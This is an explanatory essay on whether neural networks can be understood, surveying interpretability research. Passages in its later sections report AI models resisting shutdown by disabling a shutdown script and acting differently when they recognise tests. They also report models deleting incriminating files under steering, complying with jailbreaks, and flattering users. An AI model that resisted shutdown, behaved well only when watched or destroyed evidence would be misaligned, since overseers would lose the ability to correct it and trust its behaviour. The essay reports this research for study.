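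Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they could be wrong. Someone may find an intermediate language in which people could write a powerful image-recognition network directly, without training it. The hand-built curve circuit in InceptionV1 was a small step in that direction, though it covered only one family of features. They also suggest that researchers look for a proof that understanding is impossible, and they allow that future AI systems might understand networks that people can't.

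### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott think all their conceptual arguments may come down to a conflict between detail and brevity. Here is the argument with its assumptions spelled out.

1. A model's distinctive abilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes in the most advanced models.
2. People can work with an explanation only if it is very short, ideally short enough for short-term memory. That means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
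3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job, and developers would not need such a large one.
4. Therefore, any explanation that people can work with leaves out much of what the model does, including rare cases that matter for safety.

A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, but the size of a file sets only an upper limit on the complexity of its contents. The clearest illustration is grokking, in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly starts to answer new questions well. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls during this change, by measures such as the length of the shortest adequate description. The number of weights stays the same throughout.

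A network can also have many parts that do little independently. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. A full table of connections between 5,000 units has 25 million entries, but about 60,000 numbers are enough to specify one with this structure. The network was linear, so it is an unusually easy case.

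Compressing practical networks has helped less. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily reduce networks for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify, below about 100,000 parameters. At two bytes each, that is 200 kilobytes, or 200 times the suggested limit for an explanation. Correcting for file size therefore greatly narrows the gap but does not close it. The smaller networks were also no easier for people to read.

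A short explanation of a large model would not make the model unnecessary, because explaining a model is different from replacing it. A paragraph can explain how to use a telephone directory with a million entries without listing any of the numbers. Similarly, a paragraph might explain how a model retrieves facts, even if the facts take up gigabytes. This argument depends on the retrieval method being reasonably separate from the facts. If the network used a slightly different method for each fact, the explanation would grow with the number of facts.

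Requiring an explanation to fit in one paragraph is also too strict. Nobody holds an operating system or all of cell biology in short-term memory. People write long explanations, organise them and look up the part they need. They can also ask one question at a time, such as why a model made a particular mistake, and get a short answer that leaves out the rest of the model.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers the view that faithful explanations become useless because they grow more complex along with the systems they explain. He replies that biologists are undaunted even though their task is harder, since neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Full access to a network is an advantage, but people designed the training, not the mechanisms it produced. Biology is encouraging instead because biologists found organs,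 cells and molecules that they could study to some extent separately, even though nobody designed organisms either. An indexed explanation needs parts of that kind, because an index would be useless if a reader had to consult every other entry to understand one.

Even so, a good reason to want few factors is that people can then work out how new information would change a decision. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace and a raised level of the protein troponin each add one point, being over 65 adds half a point, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts one. Patients with at least two points see a specialist the same day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, so staff know that a raised troponin result would bring the total to 2.5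 and change the decision. In the same scene, a chatbot gives plausible reasons for its advice, but staff cannot tell from them how a new test result would affect that advice.

Pafla and colleagues argue that language models get their power from structure spread over many dimensions, while people need a few stable factors that they can check and change. Researchers who use a simplified stand-in for the model to find those factors may mistake their own concepts for the model's. This risk is serious for both long and short explanations. Researchers can reduce it by changing the supposed factor inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted, though each check covers only the inputs they try.

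### The rare cases

Long explanations and answers to separate questions can still miss inputs that nobody thought to ask about. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity serves cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A summary leaves out these cases, and risks often arise in them. If an explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's answers, and the model gives a billion answers a day, the explanation is wrong about a million of them every day. These errors may be concentrated in the situations that worry people.

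Hendrycks and Hiscott support this claim with a remark by Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, that searching for explanations can lead learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. Rehder's remark is about how people learn, so it gives a reason to think researchers may overlook exceptions, but it isn't evidence about networks themselves. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not measure how often explanations of networks fail in rare cases.

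An explanation of a neuron's behavior can fail when the inputs change. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron and found a compelling pattern. When they used a different collection, the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. If they had used only the first collection, they would have had no reason to doubt their explanation.

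How much rare cases add to an explanation depends on why they are rare. Some are exceptions that a network has to memorise, such as "went" as the past tense of "go", and each needs its own entry in the explanation. Others are unusual combinations of common features. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, each present in 1% of inputs independently of the others. Any particular three occur together in only one input in a million, and there are about 166 million triples, too many to examine. If the features' effects simply add up, 1,000 descriptions cover all the triples, but if every triple also has its own special effect, researchers need about 166 million more entries.

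The mistake about 9.11 seems to be partly of the easier kind, because associations with dates and Bible verses are ordinary. But Hendrycks and Hiscott describe networks as systems of countless nonlinear interactions, and if they are right about how much those interactions matter, many rare cases will be of the harder kind. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how well explanations of single features predict what happens when the features occur together.

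### The record of the methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so they cannot reveal much about what the network learned in training.

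Their other examples include pictures that strongly activate a neuron, which often look too strange to interpret, and a DeepMind study of the Chinchilla model that took months and produced only a partial explanation. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

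Potts disputes the claim that the research has been useless. He says that a method for explaining image networks led to a record-setting ImageNet classifier in 2013, and that the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. Both examples are improvements in performance, and on safety he largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery.

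This record is a fair reason to be cautious about funding particular methods, and it counts against the expectation of quick results. It is weaker evidence that large networks have no explanation people could understand, because a method can also fail when such an explanation exists but the method is unsuited to finding it.

### A chip that engineers already understood

One way to separate these two possibilities is to try the methods on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) and all their connections.

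A simulator could use this map to calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had the kind of complete access that researchers have to an artificial network. They ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and did not include the controls.

They began with the chip's version of a lesion study, in which neuroscientists see what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. For each transistor, they forced the input high so that the transistor stayed on, started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

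| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, for whatever program is running. One game might fail while the others run because only its start-up code happens to need a particular operation.

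Other methods produced results that looked much like real findings about brains:

| Method | Result | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, some with recognisable roles | There is only one physical type |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five examples shown are not directly related to the pixel's brightness |
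| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain signals | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | Registers, which store small amounts of data, influence the accumulator, which is correct | The accumulator also influences the registers, which the method missed in Pitfall |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

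Some of these results were true, but together they explained far less than electrical engineering students learn about how a processor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers. The part that adds consists of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of a few transistors each. At every level, a person can understand how the parts work together without thinking about all 3,510 transistors.

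The study therefore provides little support for the view that complex systems have no explanation people can understand. The chip has such an explanation, and the methods failed to find it despite perfect data. Jonas and Kording blame the approaches rather than the goal. They say the lesion results would have been more meaningful if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. They also want methods explicitly designed to find several levels of organisation.

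This is a warning for interpretability researchers, who also remove components to see what fails and look for inputs that strongly activate a neuron. Some of their work avoids the problem. To rebuild InceptionV1's curve circuit, researchers had to describe the function of each part precisely enough to make a new one, which nobody could do for a processor from a list of the transistors Donkey Kong needs to run.

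A sceptic can still reply that the chip has a clear explanation because engineers designed it that way. The explanation also covers only the machine, so a student can learn from it how the chip adds two numbers, but not why the ape in Donkey Kong throws barrels. That requires reading the game's program, which is a few kilobytes long and was written by a programmer. A neural network's architecture is like the chip, and Lillicrap and Kording agree that people understand it. What the network has learned is in its weights, which correspond to the program, except that in the largest models they take up terabytes and nobody wrote them.

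## The view that partial or higher-level understanding is what can be had

Some researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, doubt that anyone will explain a large network completely but still think it worthwhile to look inside one. Before he co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay against mechanistic interpretability, Hendrycks worked on an alternative that *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) describes as top-down. Researchers who use it study patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual neurons and their connections.

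The idea comes from a disagreement in neuroscience. On one view, thinking results from the connections between particular neurons, so scientists should trace circuits. On the other, what matters is the pattern that a whole population of neurons forms, which scientists can study without knowing the wiring. Zou and colleagues apply the second view to artificial networks. They believe that researchers who follow the first have explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones.

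They also think it unlikely that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. Suppose ten layers each add 1 point to the score of the right answer, and the runner-up has 5 points. If researchers remove one layer, the right answer still wins by 9 to 5, even though each layer makes a contribution that a researcher could describe.

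### Finding a direction from two prompts

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the method into a reading step, in which researchers find the pattern that goes with a concept, followed by a control step, in which they change that pattern to alter what the model does.

The simplest way to find such a pattern is to compare two prompts that differ only in the concept. One pair in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on its tests of that model, is "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

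Suppose there were only three activations, with values $(3, 2, 1)$ for the fictional scenario and $(1, 2, 0)$ for the real one. The difference is

$$d = (3, 2, 1) - (1, 2, 0) = (2, 0, 1).$$

Researchers score a new prompt by taking the dot product of its activations with $d$. A prompt with activations $(4, 1, 2)$ scores $8 + 0 + 2 = 10$, while one with $(1, 5, 0)$ scores 2, so the model seems to represent the first as much more fictional. To control the model, they subtract a multiple of $d$, which is called a steering vector when used this way, from the activations while the model is running. Subtracting $2d$ from the first prompt's activations gives $(4, 1, 2) - (4, 0, 2) = (0, 1, 0)$, which scores zero, and the later layers then use the altered activations.

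The two prompts may differ in more than the intended concept. If a second pair with different wording gives $(2, 0, -1)$, the two differences average to $(2, 0, 0)$, which suggests that the third activation only reflected the wording. Averaging more pairs removes such accidents, but it can't separate two things that occur together in every pair. If a model always becomes less cautious when it reads fiction, the vector will contain both the fiction and the lack of caution, and subtracting it will change both.

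Zou and colleagues use a more elaborate version. They show a model many texts, ask it how much of a concept each one contains, and fit a simple linear model to the resulting activations. Using their methods to make a model more honest raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This is good evidence that the model represented something related to truth and that changing the representation affected its answers. The result doesn't explain how the earlier layers compute whether a statement is true, or how the later layers use that information.

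Reading a model's activations can be useful on its own. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda described an experiment that used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to detect harmful requests. The requests contained jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. The models often complied, but the probes could still detect the harmful requests from activations in earlier layers. When the interviewer mentioned a success rate of 99.9%, Nanda warned that people would be more impressed than they should be, because attackers had so far had little chance to try to fool such probes.

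### Giving up on a complete explanation

Nanda entered the field hoping to understand everything important that happens in a model. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of an enormous success and now sees a high chance of a moderate one. His team explained its change of direction in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team accepts that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, and gives four main obstacles:

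- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when a model spreads them over several layers.
- Models increasingly work through long exchanges in which they use tools and choose tokens partly at random, which makes the algorithm that researchers have to explain much more complex.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave part of the activations unexplained, and this error shows no sign of going away.
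- Self-repair keeps experiments on single components from giving clean results.

Leo Gao hopes to avoid some of these problems by training models that are easier to interpret. Google DeepMind acknowledges progress on this approach, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

None of this proves that a complete explanation is impossible, and the team says it can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed with more time and money. Better methods might overcome the problems with superposition, sparse autoencoders and self-repair. The growing length of models' tasks is harder to overcome, because it comes from the way people now use models, and explaining one token explains very little of a task that takes thousands of them.

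The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the rules of Go are heavy tailed. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to find limits on its effects, and see how much it can achieve by understanding the legible part. Whether that is wise depends on which part produces dangerous behaviour. The team has a good chance of finding deception that works through a prominent, legible mechanism, but it could miss deception that depends on the tail. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about rare cases suggests that some deception might.

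Nanda accepts this limit. He doesn't expect interpretability ever to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because too much will remain unexplained, but he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee it either.

### Judging research by tasks

Without a complete explanation to aim for, researchers need another way to tell whether they are making progress. Google DeepMind recommends proxy tasks, which have measurable results on current models and stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when someone is testing them, the proxy task would be to stop a current model from doing so.

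The team drew this lesson from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent the first half of 2024 improving their scores for reproducing a model's activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned much more once it tried them on specific tasks.

A proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that only reacts to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a test full of them but fail on a model that deceived people strategically. The team therefore wants researchers to keep asking how their proxy task might differ from the real goal.

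Pragmatic researchers also try the easiest method first, even if it doesn't involve the network's internals. The team investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In its experiment, a model solving mathematics problems on a computer learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and it could disable the shutdown script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so. The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

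This explains one behaviour satisfactorily, because it led to a correct prediction. But it doesn't show how the network weighs conflicting instructions, so it gives little guidance about other models. Palisade researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind's team could only speculate about why, because it had no access to those models' internals.

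A commenter on the team's statement objected that the team's approach would discourage the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, and neither side offers a way to measure the right number.

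### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the team, Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or unethical actions its developers do not want, and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model was behaving well because it recognised the tests. They subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, made from a single pair of prompts, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model, but the team concludes that partial understanding was enough.

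Anthropic's account supports the main point, with several complications. The 0% came from 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself while nobody was recording its actions. In over 80% of its responses, the model mentioned that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers tried 14 vectors, four from contrasting prompts and ten from sparse autoencoder features. They subtracted each one at every token and adjusted the strength by trial and error, because a weak change had no effect and a strong one made the model incoherent. All 14 reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, but for most vectors it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero.

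The highest of 14 results tends to be above the true rate. If every vector caused misaligned actions 4% of the time, independently of the others, the highest of the 14 counts would typically be 7 or 8 in 100 scenarios. The figure of roughly 8% is therefore best read as the top of a range. The effect is probably real, because Anthropic also subtracted ten random sparse autoencoder features of the same size as the vectors, and none of them produced a misaligned action.

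The result also depended on the test:

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the tempting scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic concludes that recognising the tests explains part of the newer model's improvement, and that the rest is probably genuine.

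The two companies also describe the model's behaviour differently. According to Google DeepMind, the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspects that recognising a test made ethical principles more prominent in its processing. When steered, the model most often failed by going along with harmful instructions, not by pursuing aims of its own.

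Nanda has said that ambitious reverse-engineering was basically useless in this case. He is right about circuits, which played no part, but sparse autoencoders helped by showing the researchers that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active during training. In a separate set of 50 longer test conversations, at least two vectors increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. One came from the pair about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content.

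### When a working method stops working

Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism behind its result, so Gao's point that understanding a method helps people foresee its failure applies here.

Suppose an auditor subtracts a similar vector from a future model, and the model stops mentioning tests while its rate of misaligned actions stays at zero. The model may be well behaved, or the vector may have removed only the words while the model still recognises the test. This ambiguity matters because several vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often without making it behave any worse. The zero in the financial crime scenarios could have either explanation.

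Steering can also produce misaligned actions that have little to do with tests. In one scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted incriminating files, without the written reasoning that usually comes before such an action. Anthropic suggests that steering may have partly damaged the model's ability to reason. The vector might also have represented something related to ethics as well as the idea of a test. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because its prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, but cannot rule it out.

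One way to investigate is to use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation for a similar project. Researchers could train a model to misbehave only when it is not being evaluated, then check whether a steering vector brings out that behaviour. If it does, this would show that the vector can work, though a model trained to misbehave might respond differently from one that developed the behaviour by accident.

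Whether partial understanding is enough therefore depends on the question. It was enough to show that the score of 0% was unreliable, since a few well-controlled counterexamples can do that, but not to establish how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic suggests using circuit-finding methods to discover the mechanism, so even a successful shortcut can leave more to explain.

### Laws of training

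Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, seek understanding at a higher level still. They want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, of how training works and of quantities averaged over many weights or examples. They base this approach on physics, which explains a gas without following every molecule. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists derive it by imagining infinitely many particles, but it describes real gases well.

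One of their laws concerns how large a step training can take. Consider again the network with one weight $w$, an input of 2 and a right answer of 3. Its squared error is $(2w - 3)^2$, and the best weight is 1.5. The slope of the error changes by 8 for each unit that $w$ moves, so 8 is the curvature. Each training step subtracts the slope times a number $\eta$, the learning rate. If $s$ is the curvature, then

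$$\text{new distance from the best weight} = (1 - \eta s) \times \text{old distance}.$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, as before, the factor is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so each step brings the weight closer to 1.5. With $\eta = 0.3$, the factor is $-1.4$, so a weight of 0.5 jumps to 2.9, and every later step moves it further from 1.5. Training converges only if $s$ is less than $2/\eta$.

In a real network, the curvature differs between directions and changes during training. The sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction. Researchers trained three types of network to classify small photographs, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then stayed close to that value. With a learning rate of 0.05, it would level off near 40. Training continues even when the sharpness passes this limit, where the one-weight calculation suggests it should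 break down. This is because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness again. Simon and colleagues report that equations based on this explanation closely match the measured path of the weights.

This is an exact statement about a complicated system. People can use it without knowing what any single weight does, but for the same reason they can't use it to find out why a model refused a particular request. Lillicrap and Kording's objection to comparisons with gases is strong against attempts to summarise everything a network has learned. Simon and colleagues do not attempt that, and they compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world.

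A simplified theory can also leave out an essential part of learning. Theorists often imagine a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer. In an early version, they could solve the equations of training, but the activations inside the network hardly changed, so it learned no new features. Later researchers found that features do develop if the weights of the final layer are reduced more strongly as the network grows.

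Laws about averages can also fail without warning. The best known are scaling laws, under which a model's error on new data falls predictably as developers use more computation, more data or a larger network. In the simplest case, if ten times as much computation reduces the error by 10%, another tenfold increase reduces the remaining error by another 10%. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the laws take this form or can reliably predict the rate in advance, so nobody can be sure when the laws will stop holding. Even while they hold, a harmful behaviour that appears in one response in a million could become ten times as common and barely change the average error.

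Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics, their theory, to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they do not see the first as a replacement for the second. They think interpretability is still largely qualitative, and that learning mechanics works at too low a level to answer questions about meaning by itself. But learning mechanics might show when interpretability researchers are right to assume that features are directions, that circuits occupy particular components, or that only a few features matter for any one input. Theorists would first need a precise mathematical definition of a feature, and Simon and colleagues list finding one as an open problem.

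## What counts as understanding: a network that adds numbers

People who disagree about whether anyone can understand a neural network often have different standards for understanding. Some accept a description they can follow, while others want experiments that confirm it, or even a proof. These standards are easiest to compare on a small network that several teams have studied closely.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 226,000 weights. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it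 eventually learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

Anyone can predict this network's answers without looking inside it, by adding two numbers and taking the remainder. But knowing that rule doesn't explain how the network reaches its answers. Philosophers of science distinguish between predicting what a system will do and explaining how it works. Kästner and Crook want an explanation when they ask how a trained AI system works as a whole. Because the researchers could already predict this network's answers, everything they learned was about how it works.

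### Numbers as angles

The network's method resembles reading a clock. Suppose the modulus is 7 and the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. Their angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. This is correct because 3 + 6 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

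The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot simply add the angles. It has to multiply. If $w$ is a seventh of a turn, then

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The point for 3 is $(-0.90, 0.43)$ and the point for 6 is $(0.62, -0.78)$. The formulas combine them into $(-0.22, 0.97)$, which is the point for 2. The network then takes the dot product of this result with the point for each candidate answer $c$. That gives a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches 1 only at the right answer:

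| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers around one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network avoids this by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle with frequency $k$, adding 1 to a number moves it $k/113$ of a turn. The network's frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

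At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. The other four circles place it farther from the right answer. If the five scores simply add up, the wrong answer gets about 1.4 and the right answer gets 5.

### A description in words

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarises the algorithm in a sentence: the network maps its inputs onto rotations in the plane and combines them using trigonometric identities. This summary meets even the strict standard of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want an explanation that fits in a paragraph. However, the task takes only a few words to state, so it is a very favourable case for a short explanation.

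A good description could still be wrong about the network, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the circles in its weights. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers down into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were prominent in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores contained almost nothing but those five frequencies. The network produces a score for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer, 1.4 million in all. A formula with one adjustable number per frequency accounted for 95% of the variation in these scores.

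It would be very surprising to find such regular patterns by accident. Still, the description is incomplete. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and the other 79 fitted less well. The description also doesn't explain how neurons help to produce the products in the trigonometric formulas, since they don't multiply their inputs together. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons produced the right waves, but not how they formed them.

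### Removing and swapping parts

Experiments can show whether the network depends on the parts a description mentions. In an ablation, researchers remove a part or replace its activation and see what changes. Nanda and colleagues measured the effect on the network's loss, which is low when the network gives right answers a high probability. The network's loss was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998% for the right answer.

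When the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell by half. Replacing the activations of the 433 well-described neurons with the values from their formulas raised the loss by just 3%.

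This is strong evidence that the network uses the five frequencies and hardly needs anything else. But keeping only the ten directions improved the loss, whereas an exact description would have left it unchanged. The discarded parts must therefore have had a slightly harmful effect that the description omits. The effect hardly matters when the losses are this small, but it shows that a simplified network can perform better than the original without being an accurate account of it.

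Another weakness of ablation is that setting a component to zero can damage the network even when the component carries no information about the input. This happens if, for example, the component outputs about 5 on every input and later components rely on that value. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) therefore recommends replacing an activation with the same component's activation on another input, which keeps it within its usual range.

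To apply causal scrubbing, researchers first write down which parts of a network do which steps of a computation. They then work out which activations they should be able to swap between inputs if this hypothesis is correct. If a component represents only the sum modulo 7, for example, its activation for 3 and 6 should be interchangeable with its activation for 4 and 5, because both sums leave a remainder of 2. If it represents only the cosine of the sum's angle, researchers can also use an input whose sum leaves a remainder of 5, since 2 and 5 have the same cosine. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take activations from any input. The researchers make all these swaps together, working back from the output, and check whether the network still performs as well.

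For modular addition, the evidence from this test is thin. A researcher who had tried it commented on Redwood's post that the explanation "held up quite well", but gave no figures. Redwood itself tested other small networks. Its full explanation of a network that judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced recovered 72% of the network's performance, where 0% is the result with randomly shuffled answers. A simple account of how another network continues repeated patterns recovered 35%, which rose to 86% after the team added several more pathways.

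Passing the test would not show how a component represents its inputs, because causal scrubbing checks only which inputs the component treats alike. A component with seven arbitrary patterns, one for each possible result, would pass the test for "represents the sum modulo 7", and so would one that used angles. Researchers would need to examine the activations themselves to tell the two apart.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, thinks its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy network. He now prefers to judge work on a model's internals by practical results, much as Google DeepMind's team does.

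### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can add in a different way. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, in which a head can multiply an attention weight that depends on one number by a value that depends on the other. The second had heads that always gave the two numbers equal weight, so they couldn't do this, which made it much harder for the network to multiply.

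The second kind of network still learned to answer correctly. It also put the numbers on circles, but it took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. With a modulus of 7, 3 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint is $(-0.14, -0.17)$. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is the position of 1, $(0.62, 0.78)$. Both midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre, on opposite sides of the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name.

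The network turns a line into an answer by doubling the midpoint's angle. The midpoint for 3 and 6 is at 231.4 degrees, and the one for 1 and 1 is at 51.4 degrees. Doubling either angle, and subtracting a full turn if necessary, gives 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2.

The drawback is that a midpoint close to the centre gives a weak signal. The score for answer $c$ on one circle is

$$\left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

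For 3 and 6, the first factor is only 0.22, so the right answer beats its neighbours by 0.08, compared with 0.38 under the clock method. With a modulus of 12, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and contains no information about the sum. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

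Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. They also measured how a score changes when each number's encoding changes slightly. In the pizza method both inputs should have the same effect, because the network averages them, but in the clock method their effects should usually differ.

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects on a score (1 means identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
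| How little the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The discovery is compatible with the original explanation, which was about networks with ordinary attention. But it shows that a network can add correctly and put numbers on circles without using the clock method. Zhong and colleagues also found signs of hybrids of the two methods. Increasing the share of ordinary attention in a network made the clock method more common, while making the network wider favoured the pizza method.

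A larger gap is that most of their successful networks did not qualify as circular. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The threshold was strict, so some of the rest may have used nearly the same method. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left those for future work, so we don't yet know whether these networks can be understood as the pizza method was.

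### Proof as a measure of understanding

Researchers can easily prove how accurate this network is by running it on all 12,769 inputs and checking every answer, but this check doesn't show them how it works. Exhaustive checking is also impossible for most networks. For example, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about $10^{47}$ different prompts of ten tokens.

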